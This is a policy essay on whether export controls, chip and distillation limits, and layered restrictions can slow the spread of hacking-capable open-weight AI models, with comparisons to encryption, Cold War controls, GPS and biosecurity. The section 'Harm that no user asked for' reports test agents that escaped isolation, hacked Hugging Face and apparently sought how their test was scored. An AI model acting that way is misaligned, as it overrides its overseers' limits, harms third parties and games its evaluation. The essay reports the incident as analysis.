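Defenders used closed models to find these flaws first, as the lag in open-weight models is supposed to allow. But once they published the fix, the race lasted days, so a lag of several months in finding flaws no longer mattered. An attacker can work back from the fix to the flaw, as in the automated attack that Google described, and open-weight models can already do this. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached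 users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and a victim only had to visit a web page to be attacked.

The illustration leaves out this interval between a fix and its installation, and restricting the best closed models does not shorten it.

A few weeks before the PHP affair, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos's weights had leaked in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had by then reached a similar level and that little seemed to have changed. He reconsiders this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), written after a run of serious disclosures that people were calling "Black October". He largely stands by it but admits to being nervous. He still expects an expensive period of repair and more incidents, but not a collapse.

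The calm after GLM-5.3 is evidence against the most alarming predictions. It is weaker evidence about April, because defenders had about five months to prepare before GLM-5.3 came out. The PHP flaws don't refute Lambert either, since researchers found them with closed models and reported them.

### Chips and rented computing

Nobody can recall published weights or the drone code that anyone can download. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after the developer has lost control, but only at the right chokepoints. Restricting the file itself does little, because each copy works as well as the original. Controls can instead target what a developer needs to make the next model, especially advanced chips and perhaps also a better model's outputs to train on.

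Chips are the best candidate for a lasting restriction. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15 percent. But chips are small and valuable, and smugglers have moved large numbers of them. American prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months.

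Gomes takes R1, a strong open-weight model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, as evidence that chip limits cannot prevent capable models. That is true, but the limits may still delay them. The lag in hacking shortened while the limits were in force, so the limits did not stop China's developers from catching up. The lag might have shortened more without them, but no test can show by how much. Just Security similarly accepts that export controls may gain time but denies that they can determine who leads in AI.

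A Chinese company can rent a chip in another country instead of importing one. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued a rule against such remote use. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes its main terms. The rule adds restrictions on supplying data centres in more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China. It also requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licences. Data centres must investigate their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them.

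The government says the rule is meant to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models. The rule came too late to affect Kimi K3.1 Pro, and any effect on the lag should appear only in models trained from now on. The rule also depends on data centres recognising front companies, which chip distributors and drone dealers have often failed to do.

Running a model also takes chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even a copy compressed to half a byte per parameter would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a laptop's memory. A small gang would have to rent powerful machines or pay a company that hosts the model, and a government could require those companies to check their customers. Moonshot's licence already requires some hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement, TechInformed reports, but it places no such condition on internal use. Neither measure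 would affect an intelligence service that runs the model on its own machines. Gomes would rather build checks into the chips so that others can verify what they are running, but he acknowledges that older chips without this feature are a problem.

### Limits on distillation

Model extraction uses distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation can be much cheaper than finding good answers through trial and error, so stopping it might lengthen the lag.

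The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and says the poor hacking scores of Moonshot's Kimi K3 lend support to the charge. This is plausible, because if a closed model answers programming questions but refuses to write exploits, a model distilled from it will learn to program better than it hacks. But a developer that had too few chips, or hadn't trained its model to hack, could get the same scores.

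The later results make distillation look less important for hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, but Anthropic had supplied Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, so Moonshot is very unlikely to have collected the model's answers in bulk. Moonshot may have trained the skill separately, or general programming ability may carry over into hacking. Either way, stopping distillation completely would probably delay the next open-weight model with strong hacking skills by less than the full lag between closed and open-weight models.

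It would also be hard to enforce. Providers already monitor accounts, but a distiller can spread its questions across many of them. Distillation is also an ordinary technique that every major laboratory uses. In a joint letter in July, described by CEPA, more than 20 technology companies argued that officials should not confuse distillation with unlawful copying, and proposed "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for the unlawful kind.

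### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

The letter was part of a larger dispute that followed the launch of Kimi K3. Tech Policy Press reports that some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". In the letter, companies including Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and IBM rejected a ban on open weights, and OpenAI signed it a few days later.

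Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, made the best-known case against open weights. According to ICLE, a law and economics think tank, he argued that free models discourage investment in better ones, and that a world that relied on them would end with the state providing AI as a public service. He also saw China's free models as part of its usual strategy of aggressive exports.

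*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) replies that Ball's argument contradicts itself. If the best closed models remain far ahead and valuable, customers will keep paying for them. If customers switch to free models, they have decided that the lead is not worth the price. ICLE adds that a mixture of open and closed models helps defensive tools spread. Ball's argument is not quite contradictory, because a lead can be valuable to society but too brief for a company to recover its costs. That worry is more reasonable with a two-month lag in general ability than it would have been with a two-year lag.

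These arguments are mostly about trade and investment, and both sides have money at stake. They have little to do with keeping hacking tools from criminals. Hospitals and software companies would have to obey an American ban on using Kimi, but an attacker could still download it. American limits on Chinese drone imports are weak as a security measure for much the same reason. A ban on Kimi would also take a cheap model away from defenders whom Anthropic and OpenAI have not approved.

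Other proposals accept that open models will stay. Tech Policy Press calls a ban a terrible idea but wants developers of open models to have the same duty to reduce risks as everyone else. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make developing safer open-weight models a national priority. This could reduce the dependence on Chinese models that worries Sharma. He compares these free models to Huawei's telephone networks, with the profit coming from services sold around them. Safer American models would do little to prevent deliberate misuse, because an attacker can remove the safeguards or choose a less safe model.

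The US government could instead require American companies to get a licence before publishing weights. This would revive the question, raised in the encryption cases, of whether publishing code is speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the answer unclear for model weights and recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing scheme. Requiring a licence for Ergo would have delayed attackers very little, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, a stronger model, had already been available for almost four weeks.

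China's government is the one best placed to lengthen the lag. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and control. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for AI to be secure and controllable. Woodward and Rogoyski say an attack on Chinese interests with a Chinese model might change Beijing's mind. If Moonshot and its Chinese rivals had kept their weights private this autumn, the best open-weight model in early December might have been Ergo, and the lag in general ability would have been about six months instead of three.

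## How AI agents differ from encryption and drones

Encryption, which people often cite when they expect controls on AI agents to fail, is a fairly good comparison for open-weight models. It fits closed models less well because the provider keeps power over them. Unlike encryption and drones, AI agents can also do harm that nobody asked for.

### The argument from encryption

The argument runs as follows:

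1. The export controls on encryption failed.
2. They failed because anyone can copy software at almost no cost.
3. An AI model is also software.
4. Controls on AI models will therefore fail too.

Woodward and Rogoyski write that encryption controls failed because knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source programs while industry pressed for repeal, and that open-weight models raise the same problem in a new form. They add that experts who move abroad take their know-how with them. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue more generally in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that the United States cannot stop the spread of the most advanced AI through export controls.

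Doubts about controlling software predate today's AI models. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) cites export controls on encryption and network security tools as an example of poor regulation. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) reports that a researcher named Flynn recommended controls on AI chips but thought controls on general-purpose models would not work, because people would evade them in the same ways they pirate software.

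By Diffie and Landau's reckoning, the encryption controls succeeded for forty of their fifty years, so they failed only in part. The growth of online commerce did more than free copying to persuade the government to repeal them in 2000.

An AI model is software, but customers of a closed model, unlike Netscape's customers, never get a copy they could pass on. The argument therefore applies to a particular skill only once an open-weight model has it. In hacking, open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to match closed ones.

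Even if restriction fails in the end, Woodward and Rogoyski write, "it fails slowly", and a country shut out of the best models for months or years suffers real harm in the meantime. They are writing about America's allies, but a criminal gang shut out for the same period would lose something too. Woodward and Rogoyski would probably reply that the gang is never fully shut out, since it can download a model that is nearly as good or misuse an ordinary account.

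A single leak also does less damage to controls on hacking agents than it did to controls on encryption. A foreigner who obtained a good 128-bit cipher in 1996 never needed a stronger one, because nobody can try 2¹²⁸ keys, so the control no longer restricted that person. A hacking agent loses value as defenders fix the flaws it can find, so a leak ends the control over only one generation of agents. The difference is smaller where nobody installs the fixes, since an old agent still works on an old system.

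### Features that decide whether a control holds

Encryption, drones and AI agents differ in several ways that affect whether a government or company can restrict them.

| | Encryption | Small drones | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Almost nothing | Hundreds of dollars or more | Almost nothing for open weights; outsiders must imitate or steal a closed model |
| Scarce inputs | None | Magnets, thermal sensors | Advanced chips |
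| Can the provider watch and stop use? | No | Only through firmware, which users can replace | Closed: yes. Open-weight: no |
| Do defenders need the same tool? | Yes, most users are protecting themselves | Often, for example to intercept other drones | Yes, to find flaws and test fixes |
| Does one repair protect everyone? | No, a sound cipher has no flaw to repair | No, each site needs its own protection | Yes, once users install it |

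Open-weight models come closest to encryption, except that a large one needs powerful machines.

How much that exception helps depends on whether the machines stay scarce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium. Even so, they required a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but developers need fewer each year to reach the same ability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

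The fall in AI's requirements has been steep. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms alone halve the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. Three years contain 4.5 such periods, so the requirement falls by a factor of

2^4.5 ≈ 23.

Computing that cost $50 million in 2023 would then cost about $2.2 million in 2026, even if chips had not improved.

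Toner concludes that chip controls suit some aims and not others. They might limit how many organisations can build the clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips that train the best models, but they cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement. They are therefore more useful to a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival than to one that wants to keep a particular dangerous skill from criminals permanently.

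Of the features in the table, ease of repair most favours AI controls. A jammer protects only the airfield where it is installed, whereas a developer can write a software fix once and send it to millions of computers. Extra time may therefore help software defenders more than it helps those defending against drones. The benefit is uneven, however, because underfunded organisations with old systems face better-equipped attackers but cannot make much use of AI for their own defence, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out.

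### Cold War controls on computers

Supporters of controls can also cite the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to keep strategic goods, especially computers, from the Soviet bloc. It operated for 45 years, although no treaty bound its members. Galeev and Sastry judge in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that "for all intents and purposes, it worked".

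They give much of the credit to coordination, because the leading manufacturing countries regularly agreed on which exports to refuse. The Soviet Union also had little access to foreign engineers, who could have taught it what blueprints leave out. And it wasted much of what it obtained. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all try to buy the same IBM computer, and such rivals often outbid one another.

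Enforcement was poor throughout. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and a Norwegian state company, Kongsberg, helped supply the KGB with controls for machine tools that CoCom clearly restricted. Norway's trade ministry listed the equipment as spare parts for a civilian plant, while Japan's registered it as an older, unrestricted model. Soviet submarines became quieter and harder to detect. The United States punished both companies but left most other evasions unpunished.

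Galeev and Sastry apply this history to chips, where it fits best. Like a machine tool, a chip comes from a factory, and an inspector can at least try to follow it. They support a register of chips because CoCom usually lost track of goods once they left the manufacturer, but a register would not work for downloaded models.

CoCom also faced a weaker competitor in the Soviet Union than Western governments now face in China. Soviet computers rarely sold even within the Eastern bloc, so a customer whom the West refused had no good alternative. China makes the strongest open-weight models, controls minerals that chip production needs, and has recruited specialists from ASML and TSMC, the Dutch and Taiwanese companies at the centre of the chip industry. Even if Western governments agreed on every detail of a control on hacking agents, an attacker could still download a Chinese model such as Kimi.

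CoCom's own effect is hard to determine because Soviet planning would have held back Soviet computing even without an embargo, much as weak demand held back encryption independently of export rules. Galeev and Sastry say CoCom had mixed results even under nearly ideal conditions and advise modest expectations for today's controls.

### Satellite navigation and the search for substitutes

A control that works can still be expensive if it leads others to build a substitute, as America's ability to deny access to GPS did. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost of Galileo, BeiDou and Russia's revived GLONASS at tens of billions of dollars. Each substitute then weakened the original control, since switching off GPS has much less effect on someone whose receiver also uses BeiDou.

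Woodward and Rogoyski think that American assurances about AI are even less credible than those about GPS, because the models belong to private companies with duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government. CEPA writes that European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers after the June 2026 order.

Few countries can build their own alternative to foreign AI, as Europe did with Galileo for GPS. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American, so many of these projects shift a country's foreign dependence rather than end it.

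Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments that switch to open-weight models to store the weights on their own machines, with enough chips to run them, because a producing country could close a download site as easily as it could close a service. Following this advice doesn't require launching satellites or a decade of construction, so an American restriction on closed models could produce substitutes much sooner than the threat to GPS access did, although somebody else would have trained them.

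### Harm that no user asked for

An encryption program does nothing until someone gives it a message, and a drone that loses its signal crashes or follows preset instructions. An AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, and its user may never have considered them. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into another company in this way.

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger prototype. To see their full ability, it ran the test without the filters that customers' versions have and had made the models less inclined to refuse (OpenAI, 2026). The models were supposed to work in isolation, with no direct internet access, but they found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material for the test, and broke into its systems to get it. OpenAI first believed that they were after the answers. The independent evaluator METR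 later found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

Vetting customers would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI's own staff were running the models. They had a legitimate purpose and would have passed any check of identity or intent. An export control would not have stopped them either, since they were American staff testing an American model in the United States. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that models are especially able to carry out such operations when developers remove the safeguards. But developers sometimes have to remove them to find out what a model can do before releasing it.

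Much of the press wrote that the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that this shifts blame from the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They recommend containment, which means giving an agent only the passwords it needs, dividing the network into separate parts, being able to revoke the agent's permissions, and monitoring it closely enough to notice when it strays. Any organisation can do this on its own systems. They complain that regulators have paid more attention to the terms on which companies release models than to how anyone runs them.

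The problem probably goes beyond one careless test. California sued OpenAI over the break-in on November 16. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI answered that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge, which, if true, means the problem is not limited to OpenAI.

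Restrictions on access did affect the response to the attack. Hugging Face's investigators wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, which meant submitting real attack commands to a model. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the filters on leading closed models blocked these requests. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the passwords and keys in the records from leaving the company.

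OpenAI has since given Hugging Face vetted access. That access would have been more useful before the attack, but a company that does not specialise in security may not think to apply until it needs help. Hugging Face says it is not arguing against safeguards, and advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident. A ban on Chinese open-weight models would have taken away the model that Hugging Face's investigators used.

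### Layers, adaptation buffers and resilience

Some critics of export controls still want to restrict AI agents. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will get around any single point of control, and cites the spyware trade, where brokers and resellers have reportedly helped the industry grow despite export rules. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) also draws on that trade. Chatham House instead proposes layered controls, in which governments would limit the computing available to train powerful models, control who can send which requests to a model and how many, and check the identity of people who use advanced systems through the cloud.

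The proposed layers of control can fail together. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on his own machines avoids both the limits on requests and the identity checks, and the limits on training come too late to affect a model that already exists. If three layers failed independently and each let through one attacker in five, together they would let through only one in 125. Chatham House adds that the layers work only if allies share them.

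Toner would rather use the delay before a dangerous skill spreads than try to make it permanent. She calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", which starts when experts can clearly foresee the skill and ends when it is widely available. She is replying to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which proposes to keep dangerous models from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Toner accepts that each of these measures may be useful, but thinks a lasting ban would become steadily more invasive and less effective as the same ability got cheaper.

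The buffer is therefore longer than the lag. If experts foresee a skill *F* months before the first model has it, and an equivalent becomes widely available *L* months after that model's release, defenders have

*F* + *L*

months to prepare. With a lag of five months, seven months of warning would give them a year. They cannot scan their code with an agent that does not exist yet, but they can train staff, replace old systems and plan how to recover from an attack. Toner suggests large programmes to help the operators of essential services do this. Better forecasting has the further advantage that it takes nothing away from legitimate users.

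Forecasts are hard to get, however, and in July AISI declined to make one from its own tests. Toner also concedes that a buffer may be too short, that several threats may arrive at once, and that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She does not extend her argument to the loss of control over AI systems, where she is much less confident that society can adapt as it goes. A buffer gives no protection from a developer's own agents during a test, because the buffer period has not yet begun.

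Resilience means making society better able to withstand and recover from attacks, whoever carries them out. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They see alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, as only one part of a broad set of defences. Two of them had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that a technology can transform society and still be "normal".

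Resilience has a clear advantage over restrictions on access because it does not depend on knowing who the attacker is. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack by a criminal with a downloaded model, a spy with a false identity or an agent that escaped from a test. Woodward and Rogoyski expect that a country with little money will get more protection from basic security than from training its own model.

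The difficulty comes from another claim by Kapoor and colleagues, that AI will transform society gradually because people and organisations change more slowly than AI improves. Defence also depends on organisations. A hospital has to find money, staff and a quiet period before it can replace an old system, while a small gang has fewer such obstacles. Slow institutions could therefore delay the benefits of AI much more than they delay attacks. That makes resilience more urgent, but it also strengthens the case for using restrictions to gain some time.

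### Biology

The lags AISI reports and the counts of repaired flaws all concern hacking. Toner also applies her argument to biology, where the fear is that AI could help an unskilled person make a dangerous virus. The two cases differ enough that a delay that helps against hackers might be far too short for biology.

Developers can sometimes fix a software flaw and release the repair within days, and each fix removes one way for attackers to get in. Vaccines usually take much longer and protect nobody until they are finished. If a new defence took five years to build, a five-month lag would cover one-twelfth of the work. An old hacking agent also becomes less useful as people repair software, whereas a method for making smallpox would work as well in ten years as it does now.

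Toner's suggestions for biology include vaccines that work against many viruses, better disease monitoring, and stockpiles of protective equipment. Governments can build stockpiles gradually, so even a short delay would help with this. She also wants DNA synthesis companies to screen orders. This provides a chokepoint that hacking lacks, because making a virus takes materials and a laboratory as well as instructions. A supplier can refuse an order whichever model helped to write it.

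In the inequality for judging a control, a few months' delay would thus add less to *P* (the value of defences built during the lag) in biology than in hacking. The delay could still be worth more overall in biology, because *h*, the harm prevented each month, includes the chance of an attack that kills a very large number of people. The burden on legitimate users, *c*, may also be lower, because thousands of security teams routinely need to write exploits, while far fewer scientists need help making a dangerous virus.

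The time to prepare for AI help with known viruses and other pathogens may already be running out. Toner judged that this buffer had begun, partly because OpenAI had said that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. AISI's hacking tests don't measure how far open-weight models lag in biology, so they are a poor basis for deciding how long to withhold such help.
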